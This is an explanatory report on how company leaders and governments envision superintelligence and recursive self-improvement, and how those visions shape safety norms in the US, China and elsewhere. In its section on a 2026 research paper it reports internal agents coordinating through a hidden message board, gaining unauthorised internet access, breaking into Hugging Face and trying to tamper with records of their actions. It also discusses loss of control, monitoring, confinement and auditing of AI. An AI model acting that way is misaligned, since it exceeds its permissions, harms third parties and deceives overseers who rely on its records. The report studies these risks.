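# How national and corporate visions of superintelligence shape AI safety norms in different countries

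## What a sociotechnical imaginary is, and what superintelligence means

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. No developer has announced such a system, but several companies are trying to build one and governments have started to plan for it. Company leaders and officials publicly describe what it will do for people, who ought to build it and what could go wrong, and their descriptions differ considerably between countries. Researchers in science and technology studies, a field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other, call such a vision a sociotechnical imaginary once a society has adopted it and its institutions support it. The term comes from research on nuclear power in two countries that had similar reactors but came to expect quite different things of safety policy.

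### Superintelligence, AGI and self-improving AI

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, imagined a machine that could outdo any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he reasoned, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

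Good welcomed the prospect, and the paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But in the best-known line, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell its makers how to control it. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the line with this condition, while History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends the quotation just before it. If the condition fails, the result is what researchers now call loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

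The philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced Good's word with "superintelligence" in a 2014 book of that title, and defined it as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. He described three forms: a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster; a very large group of minds whose combined work outclasses that of any existing organisation; and a mind better in kind, as a human's is better than a chimpanzee's. Under the second form, enough copies of a merely competent system could amount to superintelligence even if no single copy were brilliant.

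Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, rightly complain that writers use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. Two company leaders who both predict AGI within a few years may have different systems in mind, and a government that plans around either leader's date also adopts that leader's definition.

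Good's argument relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI ability, but does not have to. Suppose that each round of research yields a gain *r* times as large as the previous one. With *r* = 0.5, all the later rounds together add no more than the first. With *r* = 1.2, the tenth gain is about five times the first, and growth continues until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. The length of a round also matters, since equal gains would still produce an explosion if each round took half as long as the last. Good wrote in 1965 that the explosion would "unquestionably" come, which assumes an answer about *r* that nobody had at the time.

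### How much AI research AI already does

The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 defines "AI R&D automation" as the growing delegation of research work to AI, and recursive self-improvement as full automation, with no need for human intervention. By those definitions, companies have automated a good deal of research work but have not reached recursive self-improvement. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and on some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

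Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, supplies the most detailed figures. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had written 80% of the code that the company merged into its software. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, then spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was making Anthropic's research faster. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. (The two 80% figures measure different things.) The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Outsiders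 can check only part of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

This is good evidence that AI makes AI research faster, which is one turn of Good's loop. It does not show whether each generation adds more than the last. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) surveyed the experiments and found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. The experiments had not yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

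### What a sociotechnical imaginary is

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, both scholars of science and technology studies, thought their field had paid too little attention to how people and institutions outside science promote or receive a technology. They introduced the concept of the sociotechnical imaginary to fill that gap in *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009). Jasanoff revised the definition in 2015, and *Negotiating the future of AI* (Richter, 2026), a doctoral thesis on Germany, the United States and China, reproduces the newer wording.

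The vision must be "collectively held", so a chief executive's private conviction does not qualify. It must be "institutionally stabilized", meaning that budgets, agencies, laws or training programmes keep it going after the person who first voiced it has left. It must be "publicly performed", meaning that leaders present it in speeches, plans and ceremonies, where an audience can see it and repeat it. It must concern a "desirable" future, so a neutral forecast is not an imaginary. That future includes a way of living together as well as a technology. Jasanoff writes of forms of social life and order "attainable through, and supportive of," scientific advance, so people expect the technology to bring about a certain society and expect that society to go on supporting the technology.

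An imaginary differs from a narrative or a frame, which are ways of talking, because it also involves money and decisions. Jasanoff and Kim's 2009 version of the concept tied imaginaries to exercises of state power such as choosing development priorities, allocating funds and building infrastructure. Two governments can therefore tell much the same story about AI but hold different imaginaries of it, as one comparison of national AI strategies found. Richter also counts spending meant to prevent a future, so warnings about loss of control belong in the analysis as well as promises.

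Richter admits that scholars apply the concept in very different ways and seldom specify how to measure it, which makes it easy to find an imaginary wherever one looks. Richter proposes recording the same facts in every case: who puts the vision forward, why the future is supposedly desirable, where and when it will arrive, how certain it is, and whom it will affect.

### Nuclear power in the United States and South Korea

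People in the United States and South Korea had long imagined nuclear power and nationhood together, but in different ways. Jasanoff and Kim found that the American state mainly presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run away and demanded "containment". Engineers used that word for the shell around a reactor, and diplomats used it for American policy towards the Soviet Union. In South Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development", and the state imported the technology and worked it into the country's science, industry and politics.

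Safety policy served a different purpose under each vision. A government that promises containment has to show the public that nothing dangerous will escape. It does this through licences, inspections and hearings, and an accident counts as evidence against the government itself. A government that promises development needs safety policy to keep the reactors running and the programme respectable, and it may see falling behind other countries as the greatest danger. It can respond to an accident abroad by improving the engineering without doubting the programme.

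The later history fits this reading. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the American regulator licensed no new reactor for construction until 2012. South Korea, which had opened its first commercial reactor in 1978, kept building through the 1980s and 1990s despite the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union. An anti-nuclear movement formed in South Korea in the late 1980s, but it had to oppose a programme that the state had long presented as national progress.

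Jasanoff and Kim wrote that the two imaginaries had "underwritten" these different responses, which is rightly a weaker claim than saying they caused them. Three Mile Island was an American accident, and American demand for electricity had slowed and construction costs had risen before it happened. South Korea had almost no oil or gas of its own and, until 1987, an authoritarian government that could suppress protest. A comparison of two countries cannot separate the effect of the visions from the effects of these other differences. It does give good support to the narrower point that officials in two places can regulate the same machine and both talk about safety, but mean different duties by the word.

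### Companies, vanguards and promises

The 2009 definition covered only "nation-specific" projects. Scholars have since widened it to include companies, research communities and civil society, and Richter lists studies of corporate visions for radio tags and satellite imagery. A study of superintelligence needs the wider definition, because company founders were describing superintelligence years before most governments mentioned it.

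A company's vision may never become a society's. Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist of science who studied synthetic biology, wrote in 2015 of "vanguards", small groups close to a technology that formulate a vision and work to bring it about before the wider society has accepted it. Much talk of superintelligence began as a vanguard vision. To tell whether it has become an imaginary in a given country, one can check whether a ministry has adopted the phrase and a budget has followed.

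The sociology of expectations, a branch of the same field, helps explain how a small group gets that far. It studies how promises affect events before they come true. A promise about a technology attracts money and skilled people, which make success more likely. Partial success then makes the promise more believable and attracts more of both. Promises also put pressure on competitors. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chipmakers came to plan around that timetable, each afraid of being late, and their planning helped keep the projection true. The process can also run in reverse. AI research has been through several "AI winters", when funders withdrew after earlier promises had disappointed them.

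Salvaggio sees the same mechanism at work now, calling the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom and pointing out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a $1.4 trillion valuation in the month of METR's report. The timing is only suggestive, since buyers of the shares were also paying for a business with customers.

The race narrative adds competition to the promise, with countries or firms trying to reach superintelligence first because the winner would gain lasting power. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane count a version of this narrative among the reasons development continues, since each developer believes that if it held back, a less scrupulous competitor would go ahead. Each developer that acts on this belief gives the others a reason to share it. The likely result is lock-in, in which the money and promises committed to a vision make it hard to abandon. A firm that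 has raised capital on the expectation of superintelligence cannot easily announce a change of course, and neither can a ministry that has built the data centres.

### Safety norms, and how a vision might reach them

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how to handle dangerous AI. Some norms are law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Others are company rules, which a developer usually publishes in a safety framework that describes which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it does when a model has them. The rest are informal expectations among people in a field, for instance that a developer will let outsiders examine its strongest models.

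Anthropic's rules include an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A company rule can thus be precise and still leave the company to decide whether it has been triggered. METR could publish its disagreement but had no power to act on it.

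Norms also move between levels, as when informal restraint becomes written rules, or fail to form at all. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Their colleagues largely complied, and within two years the US National Institutes of Health turned the informal restraint into written guidelines. An open letter of March 2023 asked AI developers for a similar pause and, by El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's count, gathered more than 33,000 signatures, but the industry carried on. Although the signatories expected restraint, the developers did not expect it of each other, so there was no norm for a legislature to write into law.

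Together these concepts suggest a chain of cause and effect. A company leader or a government states a vision of superintelligence, and institutions adopt it and give it budgets, plans and laws. Other governments then borrow parts of it, translate it or define themselves against it. The vision goes on to affect how risky people think AI is, how much money and regulation go into safety, and how willing governments are to make agreements with each other. Any link in this chain could be missing. For example, a vision may never spread beyond its vanguard, or a government may borrow the words while funding something else. The order may also be reversed, because a government that wants an AI industry for other reasons can pick whichever vision justifies it.

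## How company leaders describe superintelligence and self-improving AI

In September 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words on the world that advanced AI would bring. The next month Dario Amodei, the head of its American rival Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the same subject about ten times as long. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two and concludes that Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, but that both rely on the same four rhetorical moves.

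### Four moves in two essays

Amodei is the clearest example of a leader who rejects the role of prophet but still makes prophecies. He objects to AI figures who behave "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", yet he forecasts cures for most diseases, a doubled human lifespan and an "eternal 1991", meaning a permanent version of liberal democracy's victory at the end of the Cold War.

Both men also present AGI as inevitable. Altman places an Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and writes that the path to it is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". This wording implies that the destination is settled and only the speed of getting there is in question. He sums up the research in three words, "deep learning worked", which leave out the companies and investors who chose to back it.

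When these leaders acknowledge risks, they remain optimistic. Altman admits that the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive story", but in the same sentence calls the upside "so tremendous" that people owe it to themselves to work out the risks. Amodei goes into more detail, listing five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. Barkett thinks the list mainly serves to make the forecasts look calculated, since Amodei's estimates of how much AI will speed up biology range from tenfold to a thousandfold.

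Finally, Amodei implies that his company, Anthropic, is indispensable. He names it only twice and ends with the hope of playing "some small role in making it real". But readers who accept the future he describes will want someone to build it, and he runs one of the few companies that could.

This last finding is hard to test because Barkett counts a leader who praises the company as promoting it, and one who leaves it out as promoting it more subtly. Barkett acknowledges other limits. The study covers two texts of one kind from one season, and close reading can show how an author builds a vision but not whether anybody believed it. The two leaders may also have imitated each other or responded to the same market. Barkett therefore treats the essays as attempts at an imaginary, or what Hilgartner calls vanguard visions.

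### OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025

Since those essays, both leaders have begun to describe self-improvement as something their own companies are doing. At the start of 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was turning to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started". He argued that researchers already used AI to work faster, and that progress would be different in kind if they could do ten years of research in one. He called this use of AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but granted that the AI was not rewriting its own code unaided.

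Altman says developers should first solve the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term. He says they should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. At an international summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and suggested that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

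Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that by late 2026 AI will be able to work on its own at the level of a research intern, and that by 2028 a group of AI agents will carry out research with no human help (Lermen 2026). Lermen cautions that such statements come from commercial laboratories.

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he wrote that Claude's work on Anthropic's code was already speeding up the development of the next Claude, and that one generation of AI might be able to build the next autonomously within one or two years. Most of the essay concerns what could go wrong: AI systems that pursue goals of their own, terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, governments that use it to seize power, and mass unemployment.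 Amodei proposes research into how models work internally, laws requiring developers to disclose their safety tests, and a ban on selling advanced chips to China. Barkett's account, in which risks are conceded within an optimistic frame, fits Amodei's 2024 essay much better than this one.

The chip ban rests on a race narrative. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Amodei said he would prefer a slower timetable, but American companies could not slow down while rivals in authoritarian countries were building at a similar pace. He thought that without those rivals, he and the head of Google DeepMind could reach an agreement between themselves.

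In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He called this a "reluctant view" because he was not sure society was ready for what it implied. The following month Anthropic asked for "the option" to pause AI development worldwide for a time, which is different from offering to pause on its own. Critics dismissed such warnings as marketing hype, according to Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*.

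### Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025, soon after hiring researchers from rival laboratories at very high salaries. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. He envisioned an assistant that knows each user's goals and helps to achieve them, and expected people to use it mainly through devices such as smart glasses, which Meta sells. He wrote most fully about a political danger, accusing other companies of wanting to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave people to live on handouts from its output. On technical risk, he promised rigour and care about which models Meta would release openly, a change of tone for a company that had argued for open release as a principle.

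Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, also starts from the purpose of superintelligence but reaches the opposite conclusion about autonomy. Until October 2025, a contract with OpenAI restricted Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. In November, Suleyman announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that outperform experts on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and that developers keep within set limits. He thought superintelligence in medicine might be two or three years away. He asked how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and rejected the idea of a race to AGI. Altman treats early self-improvement as a sign of progress, but Suleyman has said in interviews that recursive self-improvement is one of the abilities that would make AI dangerous, along with setting its own goals and acquiring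 its own resources. He has also said Microsoft would stop work on a system that threatened to escape human control.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said for years that AGI would help scientists cure diseases and find new sources of energy. In 2025 he expected it in five to ten years, and he has since shortened that estimate. At Davos in January 2026 he doubted that AI would come to improve itself without human involvement, and added that a system that did would carry its own risks. He worries about bad actors misusing AI and about people losing control of autonomous agents. He has proposed international safeguards, including a joint research centre for AGI modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and an inspectorate to watch for unsafe projects. He has also said he would welcome a slower pace if companies and countries could agree on one.

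### Nvidia, SoftBank and Mistral

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that developers train AI on, told interviewers at a technology conference in California in September 2026 that AI had already reached AGI, defined as human-level intelligence. He said it had also reached superintelligence in some narrow fields. His example was driving, where he said automated systems had a tenth of the accident rate of people. This account comes from *黄仁勋再谈AI危险论* (杨, 2026), a condensed Chinese transcript of the interview. A car that drives well falls far short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Huang's looser definition matters politically because if superintelligence has already arrived and done no harm, governments have little to prepare for.

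Huang also thinks "recursive self-improvement" is a fashionable new label for existing techniques. Developers already let models reflect on their work, train on data that other models generate, and learn from trial and error. He said developers still evaluate a product before releasing it and check that what worked before still works. He regards these checks as basic engineering control.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, makes the largest promise. In June 2024 he told shareholders that AI would be 10,000 times smarter than a human within ten years, and that he was born to bring this about. Nobody has a scale for measuring how many times smarter one mind is than another. A year later he said SoftBank should become the leading platform for superintelligence within a decade, and he has since committed tens of billions of dollars to OpenAI. Son mentions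 few dangers. When he met South Korea's president in December 2025, he compared the gap between superintelligence and people to the gap between people and goldfish, and told the president not to worry.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, rejects the idea of artificial general intelligence (A.G.I.). "The whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God," he told the *New York Times* in April 2024, adding that he was an atheist. He warns of two more immediate dangers, Europe's dependence on a few American suppliers and the loss of skills among workers who let AI think for them. His remedy, which Mistral sells, is models that customers can run on their own machines, so that no foreign company can switch them off.

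### Do Chinese companies expect superintelligence?

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, is the clearest counterexample to the common claim by Western commentators that Chinese firms expect AGI, or merely useful AI, but not superintelligence. In September 2025 he told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was now certain but only a starting point, and that the final goal was superintelligence that could improve itself. In the last of the three stages he described, AI builds its own training systems, improves its own data and upgrades the design of its models. He did not mention any dangers or safeguards. He promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) that Alibaba had already pledged for AI and cloud computing, and its shares rose about 9% that day. The promise attracted money, much as the sociology of expectations describes.

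Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, a Beijing developer that also trades as Z.ai, is more cautious. He said in 2025 that by 2030 AI might surpass people in some respects but would still lag behind in many others. He thus expects partial superintelligence and doubts the American timetable. In May 2024 Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, in which companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks.

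Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, fits the commentators' view best. In 2023 its founder, Pony Ma, compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and said that releasing the light bulb a month earlier matters little over such a long period. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who became Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a Beijing meeting in January 2026 that AI was already helping to improve itself. He expected gradual change.

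Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within his generation's lifetime. He has said little in public about what would happen after that. At a conference in November 2025, his colleague Chen Deli gave the sharpest warning to come from a Chinese company. Chen welcomed the technology but was pessimistic about its effect on society. He predicted that AI would threaten many jobs within five to ten years and could take over most of the remaining work in the following decade. He thought technology companies should protect people by telling them which jobs would go first.

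Self-improving AI has also become an accepted topic at official events. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, told policymakers and investors at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Chow reports that Luo saw an "actionable path" to self-evolution.

The common view therefore does not hold for every Chinese firm, but it is right about emphasis, since most of these leaders sell AI as a tool for industry and none makes loss of control central to a vision. 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋为什么对“AI末日论”如此鄙夷* (2026) offers a cultural explanation, arguing that Western stories such as *Frankenstein* treat invention as a transgression, whereas Chinese legends celebrate Suiren, who mastered fire, and Yu, who tamed the floods, for solving practical problems. This does not account for Wu, who grew up with the same legends.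 Some Chinese researchers also take the risk seriously. Mindermann, McGurk and colleagues (2025), who include scientists at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, took up a proposed red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. In China, researchers express fear of losing control more than chief executives do. Chinese firms also have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, which gives their leaders a commercial reason to promise applications before superintelligence.

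### The visions side by side

| Leader | What he promises | When | Who controls it | Danger named | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Cheap, abundant superintelligence | Early versions by about 2028 | Many people, with no dominant company or country | Failed alignment; concentrated power | Solve alignment, then spread access; an international agency |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Decades of scientific progress in a few years | AI that builds its successor by 2027 or 2028 | Democracies and their companies | Loss of control, bioweapons, tyranny, unemployment | Disclosure laws, limits on chip sales, an option to pause |
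| Zuckerberg, Meta | A personal assistant for everyone | In sight; this decade is decisive | Each user, through Meta's products | Central control of AI | Care over which models to release openly |
| Suleyman, Microsoft | Expert systems in fields such as medicine | Medicine by about 2028 | People, who limit what AI may do alone | A system nobody can contain | Restricted autonomy; stopping a runaway project |
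| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI for scientific discovery | Five to ten years in 2025; sooner since | Ideally, international institutions | Misuse; loss of control over agents | Joint research, inspection, a slower pace |
| Huang, Nvidia | A new industrial revolution | AGI has already arrived | Everyone who uses open or closed models | Engineering failures; public fear | Testing, monitoring, several outside auditors |
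| Son, SoftBank | AI 10,000 times smarter than a human | About 2034 | SoftBank as the leading platform | Hardly any | None specified |
| Mensch, Mistral | Useful AI for businesses, not AGI | No date | Customers who run their own models | Foreign dependence; lost skills | Open models |
| Wu, Alibaba | Superintelligence that improves itself | No date | Cloud companies such as Alibaba | None | None specified |
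| Zhang, Zhipu | AGI, then partial superintelligence | Some abilities by 2030 | Users of open models | Severe risks, in the Seoul pledge | The Seoul commitments |
| Ma and Yao, Tencent | Gradual industrial change | No date | Tencent, inside its products | None prominent | Unhurried release |
| Liang and Chen, DeepSeek | AGI | Two to ten years from 2024 | Anyone, through open models | Mass job losses | Warnings from companies to the public |

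The leaders' views on control closely match their businesses. Zuckerberg, who sells consumer products, wants each consumer to have a superintelligence. Wu, who sells cloud computing, expects superintelligence to run on a few very large clouds. Huang, who can sell chips to all of them, wants both open and closed models to flourish. This doesn't mean they are insincere, since people tend to join or found companies whose purpose they believe in. But the match gives governments a good reason to ask what a leader sells before adopting that leader's vision.

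### Twenty-two researchers and Huang

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September 2026, sets out what self-improving AI could do. Its contributors come from universities, policy institutes and leading laboratories, and include Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Dawn Song signed as a Berkeley professor but is also a vice-president for AI research at Meta, according to a South Korean news report, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026).

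Their argument starts from how much research AI already does. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. These AI researchers would build better AI, which would increase their number again.

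Whether the self-improvement loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which compares the growth in research labour from better AI with the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Earlier work on three fields of AI research put the central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

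Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates rest on limited data and that a shortage of computing power could stop the process. The available evidence suggests that better software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if the experiments needed to improve AI must grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody outside the companies knows whether that condition holds. Training a large model can also take three months or more, regardless of the researchers' skill.

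They name three dangers. New abilities might develop faster than society's defences, since a virus spreads by itself but a vaccine must reach each person separately. People might lose oversight of research they no longer do themselves. A modest lead might also become decisive, which could tempt a rival state to strike first. They cite a real case of lost oversight, in which OpenAI assigned about 1,200 internal agents to separate security tests. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

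The paper recommends that governments require companies to report how far they have automated research, and consider placing independent auditors inside them. It also calls for ways to pause particular research workloads, limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow, and work on methods of verifying international agreements. It warns that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

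Huang had spent the month arguing against such warnings. He told CBS News there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. He also called Altman and Amodei irresponsible for spreading "doomsday narratives" and said they must have "ulterior reasons". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism* (Hong, 2026) collects these remarks and notes that faster AI development sells more Nvidia chips. President Donald Trump phoned while Huang was on stage in September and called the warnings a hoax, and Huang told the audience that robots would not take over the world. After the 22 researchers published their warning, *“AI 지능 폭발 통제 못하면 인류 멸망” vs “AI는 폭주 안한다”* (김, 2026), a report in the South Korean daily *Segye Ilbo*, set it beside Huang's statement that AI does not run out of control.

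Huang is less dismissive of safety than these remarks suggest. In August he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and Dina (2026) points out the shift in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. The two statements are compatible, since a laboratory can lose control of a system without the world ending by 2030. He called safety "paramount" and suggested that several independent auditors, who would check one another, examine the leading laboratories much as accountants examine a company's books. On the day the researchers published their warning, Nvidia launched software to confine and monitor AI agents, and said the software could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

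He argues mainly that forecasters have often been wrong, citing predictions that AI would replace radiologists within five years and write 90% of all code within a year. The radiologist prediction is a fair example. The coding prediction was too early and too broad, but AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, so that prediction is weak evidence that warnings about automated research are invented.

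Huang and the researchers differ over where the danger lies. Huang relies on companies testing a product before its release, and accepts that self-improvement may go on inside the laboratory in the meantime. Chan and colleagues worry about that period because companies use their strongest research systems internally first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing an internal evaluation, so testing products before release would not have stopped them. Better confinement might have, which makes Nvidia's own software a better answer to the researchers than Huang's forecast of zero risk.

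### Whose power the visions serve

Critics of the superintelligence debate think that such forecasts, alarmed or hopeful, mainly benefit the people making them. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan calls executives' forecasts "politics masked as predictions". He argues that by warning of catastrophe, the builders of AI present themselves as its reluctant guardians, a role that requires vast capital and little regulation. In his view, the forecasts also draw lawmakers' attention away from people whom AI already affects, such as warehouse workers under automated surveillance. He adds that the predicted date is always five to twenty years away, close enough to justify investment but too distant for anyone to be held to account.

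O'Sullivan's best evidence is the struggle over OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour, employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them all. Altman returned within days and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of saving humanity gives way once it threatens capital. The episode shows that a board set up to restrain the company could not do so. It is weaker evidence of motive, since many employees also stood to lose valuable shares, and some may have believed that OpenAI was safer with Altman than without him.

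O'Sullivan and Barkett explain similar language differently. O'Sullivan describes a deliberate strategy, while Barkett thinks that a firm at the frontier, with high stakes and few rules, is under pressure to talk this way whatever its leader intends. Barkett also thinks the talk helps create the authority it seems to express. If Barkett is right, replacing a chief executive would do little to change how a firm talks.

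Defenders of the leaders reply that warning of these risks goes against the leaders' commercial interest, since companies do not normally say that their next product might kill everyone. Amodei's warnings put him at odds with his industry's main chip supplier and with a president who calls such fears a hoax. Clark and Pachocki signed a paper that proposes auditors inside companies like their own. People without products to sell are also alarmed. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* acknowledges that companies have a reason to create hype, but notes that Hinton and Bengio also expect superintelligence in as little as five years. The institute campaigns on AI risk, but it reports their views correctly. In interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, Field and colleagues found that 20 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.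 The academics interviewed were more sceptical of an explosion than the people from the laboratories, which partly supports O'Sullivan.

The reply refutes the claim that the danger is merely a sales pitch. O'Sullivan wrote that arguments about uncontrolled AI had developed "utterly disconnected" from how engineers build it, but the Hugging Face break-in has made that judgement out of date for now. The reply does not show that the people issuing the warnings gave up much by doing so, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful also tells investors that it is powerful and attracts researchers who want to work on the problem. A better test is whether a company accepts less money or a later release because of a danger it has named. That depends on its safety framework and on what it does when the framework conflicts with its plans. Co-writing a paper is a weaker commitment, because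 Clark and Pachocki cannot bind their employers by doing so.

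## How the United States government turned a vision of winning into policy

Unlike a company's chief scientist, a president can direct agencies and money and, under some laws, stop a company from selling a product. Since 2025, Donald Trump's administration has used these powers to pursue a vision in which the United States wins a race for AI. The White House set out this vision in a July 2025 plan and added some oversight in June 2026. Trump presented the vision to the United Nations that September.

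### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its three signatories, who included David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, compared the contest to the space race. They reasoned that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" would set the world's technical standards and gain most of the economic and military benefits. They wrote that winning would bring Americans new drugs, materials and sources of energy, along with a higher standard of living, and that AI would help workers without replacing them. Their case for dominance did not depend on anyone building superintelligence.

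Most of the 90 or so actions recommended in America's AI Action Plan concern speed. The plan calls for agencies to repeal rules that slow AI down, exempt data centres from some environmental reviews and offer federal land for building them. It recommends selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications so that they do not come to depend on China, and keeping advanced chips from rivals, perhaps by using features that reveal a chip's location. It also recommends that budget officials consider each state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds, and give less where those rules might make the money less effective.

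The plan contains more safety work than its language of victory suggests. It acknowledges that the inner workings of the most advanced systems "are poorly understood" and proposes a military research programme on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), control and resistance to attack. It asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department, to examine whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It would also require any institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. LawAI, a legal research institute, judged the interpretability proposals useful and thought guarding against weapons risks should be a priority for both parties.

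The drafters supported the interpretability work because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. Safety research would thus help the United States use AI more fully, much as safety policy kept reactors running under South Korea's "atoms for development". The dangers they described were theft, misuse by enemies and unreliable systems, and they did not plan for AI that improves itself until people can no longer stop it.

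### The order of June 2026

The White House had already invited leading AI executives to the signing of an executive order on advanced AI when Trump called it off on 21 May 2026. He said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Twelve days later he signed a text that Lennett describes as nearly identical (*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

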